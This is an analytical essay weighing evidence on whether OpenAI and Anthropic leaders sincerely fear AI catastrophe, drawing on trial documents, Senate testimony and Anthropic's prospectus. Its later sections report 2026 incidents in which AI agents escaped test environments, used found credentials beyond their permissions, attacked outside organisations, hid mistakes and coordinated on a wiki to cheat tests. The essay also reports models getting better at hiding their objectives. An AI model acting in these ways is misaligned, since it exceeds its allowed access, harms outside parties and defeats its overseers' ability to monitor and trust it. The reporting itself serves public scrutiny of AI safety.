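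The email shows private optimism too. Brockman believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. Sutskever had told Musk in July 2017 that robotics "should be completely solved" within three years. He also said that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks). He expected to find the algorithm within another two to four years. The forecasts about safety and robotics were badly wrong. They suggest that the founders considered AGI a real and fairly near prospect, though both men were asking Musk for resources at the time.

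A second-hand report from April 2018 is less open to that objection, because the people it describes were not pitching to anyone. Shivon Zilis, Musk's link with OpenAI, told him after talking to Altman that the company's program for playing the video game Dota was improving sharply. This was apparently causing people inside the company "to worry that the timeline to AGI is sooner than they'd thought".

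### Who should be in charge

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that a nonprofit probably could not raise enough money, and spent weeks arguing over who would control a for-profit company. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. They also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they wrote. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough.

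In the email, the two men admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They compared this mistake to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because, deep down, they do not expect to succeed in building AGI. This remark about AI experts is a bit like Addison Yeaman's about nicotine. The two men made it in passing, to illustrate another point, and expected their readers to agree, so it is better evidence of a shared belief than a promise about safety in a funding proposal.

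Fear of a dictator is different from fear that AI will escape everyone's control. A person could think AGI would be perfectly obedient and still be terrified of Hassabis or Musk owning it. Most of the anxious messages from 2016 to 2018 are about ownership. Only a few passages are about AI escaping control and the risk of extinction: Altman's essay, Sutskever's reply on openness, Brockman's sentence about everyone dying, and Sutskever's remark in the September 2017 call notes that one way to put the mission was "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI" ("ex risk" being existential risk).

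Worry about ownership also suited the people who voiced it. In February 2018, as Musk was leaving the board, Zilis told him that there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. In the same exchange, Musk said he planned to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. Both sides were still making this kind of argument at the trial. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of the safety mission, while Altman said that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. OpenAI's lawyers got the witness Rosie Campbell to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Altman testified to a "hair-raising"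 moment when Musk was asked what would happen to his control after his death and said that maybe he should pass it to his children (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

"Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance organisation, asked in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. "It's power." He may be right about the motive, but the fears could still have been real. Anyone who expects AGI to decide the future has an unusually strong reason to want to control it. The struggle for power is, however, evidence against the idea that fear made these people cautious about their own ambitions.

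### Brockman's journal

A diary is usually better evidence of belief than an email, because the writer is not trying to persuade anyone. Brockman's diary was damaging enough that the judge in *Musk vs. Altman* quoted it in a January 2026 order, according to Roytburg (2026). In one entry he asked, "What will take me to $1B?" Roytburg dates the entry to September 2017, while PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* puts it in August and says the document does not name its author.

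In his entries from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company, and thought Musk would be right. He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

OpenAI's longer extracts make this look less damning. By the company's account, Musk was demanding that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit on his terms, and they refused because they did not want to make a promise they might break. In the same entry, Brockman wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and recorded Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". The company's reading of the "lie" sentence is reasonable, since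 a man planning to deceive someone would not normally list the deception as a reason to avoid a statement. It is a weaker explanation of Brockman's admission that Musk's complaint would be correct.

The published entries from Brockman's journal contain a lot about money and almost nothing about catastrophe. This may reflect how they were chosen, since Musk's lawyers were looking for passages on the nonprofit and OpenAI printed more of the same pages in reply. Someone would have to read the rest of the journal to find out whether Brockman worried about extinction in private.

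PC Gamer quotes the line "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad" from another note, which is undated. It attributes the note to Altman and guesses that it is from about 2018. The note shows ambition more than any view of the risk. In August 2018 Altman told Musk that he would probably take no shares in the new for-profit company, but might want some if it turned out that they "weren't going to build AGI but were going to build something valuable". This condition suggests that he did not think AGI was only a slogan.

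### The removal of Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and reinstated him within days. The sworn evidence about the dismissal is mostly about whether his colleagues could trust him, although outsiders often describe it as a revolt over safety.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors. It begins by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. In his deposition of October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that he had wanted the board to dismiss Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he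 thought that if Altman learned of the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Because Sutskever tried to keep the memo secret, it is probably a frank record of what he believed.

Sutskever's memo is much weaker evidence that the accusations were true. Most or all of its screenshots came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people the memo discusses, and when a lawyer asked why, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". So where Murati's testimony and the memo overlap, they are little more than one source.

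They overlap on the episode most relevant to safety. OpenAI had a deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, one of the company's senior lawyers, found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", and sent the model to the board to be on the safe side. Yet she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", as Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. She wanted him to remain chief executive. She used "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk that OpenAI would fall apart, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

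Zilis, who had joined OpenAI's board after Musk left it, testified that the directors "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". They may have been alarmed by the product or annoyed at hearing about it late, and the wording suggests annoyance more than alarm. She now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness. TechCrunch lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the directors' red flags. At the trial Musk's lawyer also cited a former director's phrase, a "toxic culture of lying" (DW), which would be a serious complaint at any company, whether or not its products were dangerous.

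Both kinds of worry appear in remarks from 2023 that the journalist Karen Hao reported and Fortune (2025) repeated. Murati told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever said he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", which implies that he thought AGI could do a great deal of harm. But the remarks are mainly about Altman, and they do not show whether either speaker thought AGI would be dangerous under a chief executive they trusted.

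The most extreme view in the deposition is that of Helen Toner, a director. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner answering, in even more direct words, that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that moment his own answer was "definitely 'No'". He then signed the letter calling for Altman's return, and he testified at the trial that he did so to try to save the company (Fortune (2026)). If he had thought OpenAI was about to cause a catastrophe, he would probably have let it collapse. His choice fits a milder worry, or a belief that someone less careful would take OpenAI's place.

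### Other companies and later years

The lawsuit disclosed only OpenAI's files. In them, people who did not work at Google DeepMind describe it as the rival they feared. Anthropic appears mainly in Sutskever's account of a call during the weekend after Altman's removal, when Dario and Daniela Amodei discussed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. He recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

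A leaked draft announcement is a different sort of evidence, because a company's staff write it for outsiders to read. One example is the draft announcement of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which became public in spring 2026. Comparing such a draft with the final announcement can show whether the company toned its warning down or played it up. A close match would show that the company kept to its message, but not whether it believed what it said.

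Musk's lawyers had every reason to look for a message from OpenAI's first years in which Altman or Brockman called the danger a fiction, because it would have suggested that the founding mission was a pretence. No such message appears in the collected emails or on Field's list, and PC Gamer's writer, who went through nearly all the released documents and sided with Musk, does not quote one. The search had gaps. For example, Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, which his lawyer said Musk's side had never asked for. Still, a hostile reader has searched these files, so the lack of such a message is some evidence that the founders were sincere. Sutskever's reply on openness and the passing remark about AI experts add to that evidence, and together they make it fairly likely that several of the founders really did fear a catastrophe between 2015 and 2018.

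The evidence for the years since is weaker. Field's list runs to 30 April 2026 and has 44 exhibits, but only eight date from 2020 or later. Three are Musk's public posts, one is a news article, and four are text messages about Microsoft's investments, OpenAI's valuation and its corporate structure. The depositions and later exhibits add the 2023 fight over Altman's job, when the people involved were writing mostly about him and each other. These records do not contain a private estimate from Altman or Brockman of how dangerous OpenAI's current models are, or how likely the next ones are to kill anyone.

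## What executives say in public and under legal penalty

In the documents from Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's leaders give no recent private estimate of the danger, and the case barely covered the other companies. Outsiders can still look at what executives say when the law could punish them for lying.

A lie under oath can carry a heavier penalty than a lie on a podcast, so an insincere executive should be less willing to tell it. Suppose an insincere chief executive would give a useful speech with probability 0.9 but repeat it under oath with probability only 0.5, while a sincere one would do either with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio in favor of sincerity is then about 1.06 for the speech and 1.9 for the testimony. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would depend on whether the executive thinks anyone could prove the lie. Proving it usually takes private papers, so sworn testimony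 is most informative when the speaker knows that such papers exist and might come out.

A penalty can also distort what people say, especially if it applies to only one kind of falsehood. Securities law punishes a company much more readily for leaving out a risk than for listing one that never materializes, so company lawyers list every risk they can think of.

### Seven tobacco executives under oath

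On 14 April 1994, the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. Congressman Ron Wyden asked each whether he believed nicotine was not addictive. Six said they believed it was not addictive. The seventh, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds, replied that cigarettes did not meet the "classic definition" of addiction because they do not intoxicate.

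Within weeks the press was reporting on the stolen Brown & Williamson papers, including Addison Yeaman's 1963 memo on nicotine. The Justice Department investigated the seven men for perjury but charged none of them. Wyden had asked what they believed, so a prosecutor would have had to prove what each man thought, and a lawyer's memo is weak evidence of what someone who ran the company thirty years later believed. Jeffrey Wigand's testimony about Brown & Williamson's chief executive, one of the seven, was more direct evidence, but it was one dismissed employee's word. In January 1998 tobacco executives told Congress that nicotine was addictive in the sense people by then used the word.

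So the oath did not get the truth out of them, probably because they did not expect to pay the penalty.

### Altman and Amodei before the Senate

Sam Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted what Altman's 2015 essay said about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who was testifying beside him, then pointed out that Altman had not told the senators what his worst fear was. Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added, "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong".

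This was much milder than what he said when no penalty applied. In an interview that January he had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and two weeks after the hearing he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. An oath does little to prevent this kind of softening, because the Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that an answer that is literally true but does not address the question is not perjury.

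Altman toned down his warnings at a televised Senate hearing. This may be evidence that they weren't advertising, since an advertiser would have had little reason to soften them there. But he might also have exaggerated elsewhere and retreated, under oath, to claims he could defend. The extinction statement doesn't help settle which explanation is right because signing it carried no legal risk.

At the 2023 hearing Altman had proposed a government agency to license the most capable AI systems. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". This was strictly a change of view about the remedy, and he could have lost faith in regulators without becoming less afraid of AI. The new position also suited OpenAI, and the hearing was about how to win the AI race. A private message from that spring about how dangerous he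 thought the next models were would help explain the change, but none has become public.

By September 2026, Altman was publicly expressing worry again. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman agreed within hours and added that the need to slow down had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. This is a factual claim about private conversations rather than a statement of concern, and OpenAI's messages from August 2026 could confirm or refute it.

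In July 2023, Amodei testified to senators that within two to three years AI systems might be able to supply the missing steps for a large biological attack. A forecast with a date is riskier to exaggerate than a general warning because people can check it later. But the risk is to his reputation, since nobody could prosecute him for saying that something might happen.

### What Anthropic told investors

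Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. Its risk factors section fills 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which also builds AI models, spent 38 of more than 250 pages on risk factors.

Before the filing, The State of AI argued that Anthropic had been able to discuss existential risk with few consequences, and that this would change once officers and directors had to sign a document about it. The argument is half right, because signing gives the company a strong reason not to omit a danger but little reason not to include one it does not believe in. If a prospectus leaves out an important fact, investors can sue the company, its directors and its banks without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. But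 they have little to sue over if Anthropic lists extinction as a risk and it does not happen.

Anthropic's lawyers would have found this risk especially hard to omit because Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment research, had posted his own estimate of the chance of extinction in September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the wording as a puzzle and tried out some options. In the final version, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists even "within our organization". After Hubinger's post, Anthropic would probably have had to write much the same even if its executives privately thought he was being silly.

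The length of the risk factors section is not much of a guide either. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows that Anthropic's section runs to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600. But the second longest, at 50,400 words, is from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and those are not generally expected to cause human extinction.

Other parts are specific enough to be stronger evidence. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Because these are claims about events, they can be false in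 a way that a phrase like "could pose risks" can't. Lawyers also had a reason to include them, because American courts have treated it as misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened.

Anthropic also told investors that no insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It said that its models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so misbehaving models could undermine the work meant to catch them. These warnings are more specific than stock phrases, but they end with the usual language about how events "could adversely affect our business". The passages that reporters quoted give no probability or date for a catastrophe. For a probability, Nolan cited Amodei's personal estimate, made outside the filing, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

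The prospectus broadly matches Amodei's public essays, with some differences in what each makes precise.

| Subject | Prospectus, October 2026 | Amodei's September 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | A swarm of agents might take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
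| Speed | Models may improve faster than the company can develop and test safeguards | AI that builds better AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it |
| Studying the models | Models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so measurements of alignment may become less reliable | Current models are a "gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong |
| Competition | Success depends heavily on having the best models | Companies must slow the rate at which models improve |

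The company could be sincere in both documents in the last row, even though they seem to contradict each other. It could want everyone to slow down and still fear what would happen to its revenue if it slowed down alone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a report on the draft, says that the company also stressed the need to keep releasing models, which is the business that investors are buying shares in, and admitted that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

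Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to warn of existential risk in such extreme terms in its risk factors. If so, SpaceX's risk factors did not go as far, although Elon Musk has testified that AI "could kill us all". This weakens the idea that lawyers force such a warning on every AI company. It also shows that the lack of one is poor evidence that executives are unworried, because Musk has been warning about AI for more than a decade.

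OpenAI's risk factors would make the best comparison. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's filing would be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares. OpenAI's lawyers have the same reasons to list every risk, so the specific disclosures would be the interesting ones, such as what the company says about its models' attack on another company's systems that summer.

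### What Amodei said in 2026

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He also warned against "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and said that nothing in the essay was meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood". He favoured limited rules for now. He wrote that much stronger action might eventually be needed, but that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a "positioning statement".

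Eight months later he said he had the evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 agents took part.

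The September essay looks more like a real change of view because Amodei had said in January what would change his mind. Someone who simply wanted attention would have had little reason to play down the urgency in January. However, the condition was vague, and he decided for himself when it had been met.

The day after the essay appeared, CBS News broadcast an interview under the headline *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei: "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*. It is hard to know how much of a confession this is, though people have quoted it as one, because the quotation names no company and the words "about AI risks" are the headline writer's. Folk (2026), in *L’industria dell’AI ha mentito sui rischi*, calls the remark a mea culpa in the headline and an accusation against the industry in the summary. If Amodei meant that his competitors had denied dangers they knew about, he was criticising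 rivals. An admission that Anthropic had lied as well would be far stronger evidence, since it would damage the person making it, but the headline alone doesn't justify that reading.

Amodei responded more clearly to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," he told CNN, as quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The blogger points out that they agreed about the danger but not about what to do. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". It is also unclear from the CNN quote whether Amodei accepted Coxon's charge that executives voice more fear in private than they show the press.

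### The charge that the warnings are marketing

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the accusation most directly when he wrote on X in October 2025 that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture here means getting rules that burden competitors more than the company asking for them. The following month, Yann LeCun told a senator who was alarmed by an Anthropic report on a cyberattack, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." This accusation of bad faith is hard to reconcile with his later view that Amodei is deluded.

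Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) made the same complaint in the rest of its headline, "Conveniently, It's the Kind Anthropic Can Afford." According to PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport considers the executives' warnings misleading and calls them "doom trolling."

In a 2025 interview, Amodei angrily denied that he warns about AI in order to control the industry, a suggestion Fortune (2025) links with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Decoder reports that he said in the same interview that business leaders sitting on "20 trillion dollars of capital" were the ones dismissing safety concerns as a power grab. He is right that his critics have interests too, but that doesn't show that he means what he says.

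Some evidence suggests that commercial plans affect what these executives say. Amodei once predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. By August 2026 he was describing AI as a multiplier of output, and Altman had changed his message in a similar way as both companies prepared to sell shares, according to Fortune (2026). In the same months, both men became more alarming about catastrophe. Neither change gives much support to the idea that their warnings are marketing, because that idea could explain both softer and louder warnings. Customers may, for example, mind losing their jobs more than they mind a distant apocalypse.

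The charge could be confirmed by a private message in which an executive admits that a warning exaggerates what he believes, or by an internal forecast that treats catastrophe as negligible while executives publicly put its probability at 10% or more. Plans to use a warning to get publicity or favourable laws would be weaker evidence, since people also plan how to promote warnings they believe. Altman's 2015 email about when to release a letter on regulation is this weaker kind of evidence.

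No internal document has come out showing that executives privately contradicted their public statements about risk. This is some evidence that OpenAI's executives meant what they said in its early years, because Musk's lawyers had a reason to look for such a document. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic, because no opponent is known to have searched its executives' messages for one. If Anthropic sells shares to the public and the price falls after an accident, shareholders may sue, and their lawyers could then obtain what executives wrote about the danger while the prospectus was being drafted.

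Some of what Anthropic's staff say would make poor advertising. In the post where he confirmed that his colleagues fear extinction, almost seven weeks before the prospectus appeared, Hubinger also said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A warning that the product is powerful may attract investors, but admitting that nobody knows how to control it has a less obvious commercial use. Still, as Ortutay notes, the company courts business customers by emphasising safety, and some buyers may take candour as a sign of it.

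### Building anyway

Anthropic keeps building AI, which is the hardest fact to reconcile with Amodei's sincerity about its risks. Most people who thought a product had a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity would not sell it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race, preparing to go public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine, and recommends taking Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

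The timing of Amodei's support for slowing down invites suspicion. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to learn much from, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That argument is reasonable, but it means that in his view slowing down became sensible at about the time Anthropic took the lead. He also promised that coordinated pacing would let companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", an arrangement that would appeal to both a frightened leader and a cynical one.

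In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. He also argues that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practices, and does this best when it is in the lead. He admits that being in the lead also speeds everyone up.

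This is at least consistent. Suppose he believes the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic stays in the race and 25% if it leaves the field to less careful companies. He would then be terrified and keep building, and on those numbers he would be right to. This reasoning depends on the five-point difference. He has published no calculation for such a difference, and anyone in his position would like to believe in it. He could be sincere about the danger and still be fooling himself about his own part in it.

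Sacrifices would help to show that worry about extinction governs what Anthropic does. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In one publicly documented case, in February 2026, it refused to allow the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using them, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it could lose other customers over the dispute. The stand was expensive, but it concerned surveillance and weapons, and a company could take it without fearing extinction.

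The September commitment was less demanding. As Franzen explains, Anthropic promised to give outside safety evaluators permanent access like that of employees, but did not promise to pause or slow its own training. Altman said OpenAI would also provide such access. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Giving them access slows the company little, but it is a strange thing to offer if private conversation inside the company is very different from the speeches, because the evaluators may overhear it.

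Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". Because the promise depends on a belief, the company could continue indefinitely without breaking it, as long as its leaders stayed confident. Testing the promise would require a record of how confident they are now and what would change their minds. The evaluators' job is to check safety practices and report incidents, which does not obviously include asking executives for such a record.

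## Dangers AI companies knew of before the public did

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman warn that AI could escape human control. Their companies could still be hiding incidents in which AI has already misbehaved, much as cigarette makers denied that nicotine was addictive while their own scientists wrote that it was. Silence alone doesn't prove this, because a company may not have noticed an incident, may be unsure what happened, or may be slow to publish or withholding details that would help an attacker. A company is concealing an incident only if someone with the authority to publish understood it and chose to keep outsiders from finding out.

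### The report of tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents", Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop: Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Axios, 26 September). Mills attributed the number to unnamed sources and did not say how many there were or where they worked. The figure covers any case in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", including failed attempts and tests in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour to see whether the safeguards held. Most had caused no known harm in the real world.

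Mills wrote that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knew, though the companies had already published many figures. That week Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of the runs of one experiment, in which the model could not complete its task any other way. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources said that the companies do hundreds of thousands of runs or more. Ordinary tests would presumably produce fewer escape attempts, but models can also misbehave in many other ways. Anyone who had read the published rates could therefore have guessed that there were thousands of incidents in total.

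Readers could not have worked out from the rates what the worst cases were, though OpenAI had described some of them. It disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and on 16 September it published six more incidents, including some in which models hid their mistakes or looked for login details they had no permission to use (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In the days before the Axios report, it also admitted that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mills's sources said that many other incidents had not become public.

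OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Altman wrote that the company's review of past incidents had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models. None of this contradicts the figure, but a count that mixes failed attempts, deliberate provocations and real break-ins would be hard to dispute. The report is good evidence that the companies had a large backlog of cases to examine, but weak evidence that they were hiding many serious ones.

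### What the companies found late

Much of the backlog existed because nobody had read the records. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of them and uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia AI chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*. AI systems pick out possible cases for human investigators to check.

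Anthropic also relied on AI to search its records, and the search missed an incident. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). In August, its staff came across a fourth while preparing transcripts for METR (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

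| Incident | Happened | Company noticed | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model attacks an outside machine during a security test | January 2026 | August | By mid-September |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages | From 24 May | Someone using OpenAI's network visited on 21 June | 4 September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI model spends cryptocurrency without permission | 26 June | September | October |
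| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | After more than a week | July |

The January attack and the cryptocurrency payment look like late discoveries. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by mid-October had happened in May or June, and that the company found or disclosed them months later. OpenAI began the broad review only after the Hugging Face attack. A company can't conceal incidents it hasn't noticed, but it may still be to blame for not looking for them, which is closer to Jennifer Lackey's charge that a company should have known.

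Uncertainty explains other cases better. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. According to TechSpot, a notice does not always mean a break-in, because OpenAI also sends one when it can't tell whether the information an agent collected was meant to be public.

Simple delay in disclosure is harder to assess because the companies rarely publish the date they understood a case. For example, an intrusion into an Australian government website happened in June, and the authorities heard about it in September. OpenAI has since set targets of six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complicated cases involving other organisations, which outsiders would most like to hear about, can take longer.

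Security can be a good reason to withhold details. When OpenAI's models find flaws in other people's software, the company reports them privately first under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. It expects its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to fix, but reserves the right to publish in the public interest (OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). This reasoning would justify leaving out how a model got into a system, and sometimes whose system it was. It probably justifies one of the October disclosures, which describes an intrusion into a government website without naming the site, although OpenAI did not immediately answer when Forlini asked which site it was.

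Outsiders also found some of the incidents, so the companies did not fully control what became public. In August the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### The German wiki

OpenAI's handling of the German wiki is the best candidate for concealment. For about a month from 24 May, its agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, as a message board for exchanging tips on cheating in tests. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits in late August. In Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said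 OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation.

OpenAI replied that claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. This narrow denial does not address whether officials already knew. The company acknowledged the incident the next day but did not immediately answer when asked why it had waited (Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026)).

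Part of the story doesn't depend on anonymous sources. According to SiliconANGLE, addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first visited the wiki on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and the agents stopped editing the next day. Someone at OpenAI had probably noticed the problem and stopped it, nearly eleven weeks before the public heard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack and decided not to tell anyone. But whoever stopped the agents may not have been someone who decides what the company publishes. Reuters' sources said only that officials learned of the problem some weeks before September, so executives may have heard much later than the person who stopped it.

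OpenAI says it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and written it up in technical publications. That explanation is believable for June but much less so after July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also coordinated through an improvised message board, and anyone who knew of both cases would have seen the resemblance. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). Security is also a poor excuse for not telling the public, since anyone could edit the wiki and a short notice would have given attackers nothing new.

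OpenAI's leaders probably concealed the wiki incident for some weeks. The company confirmed it within about a day of the Reuters report, whereas the cigarette makers kept denying what they knew for decades. OpenAI also sent the European Commission a report, though the Commission would not say when it arrived. If it arrived before September, OpenAI told a regulator about the incident while keeping it from the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit cleanly into any of the European reporting categories. OpenAI's complaint about unclear standards is therefore at least partly fair.

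### Staff doubts about unreleased models

The second Axios report, *Scoop: Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), was published on 24 November. In it, more than two dozen sources described debates about models that OpenAI and Anthropic were using internally. They said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, but others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The headline on the page, about models "too powerful to ever release", reflects only the more pessimistic view.

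In their replies, neither OpenAI's spokesperson nor Anthropic's denied that employees have doubts. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases and had already shelved one model over safety concerns. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests.

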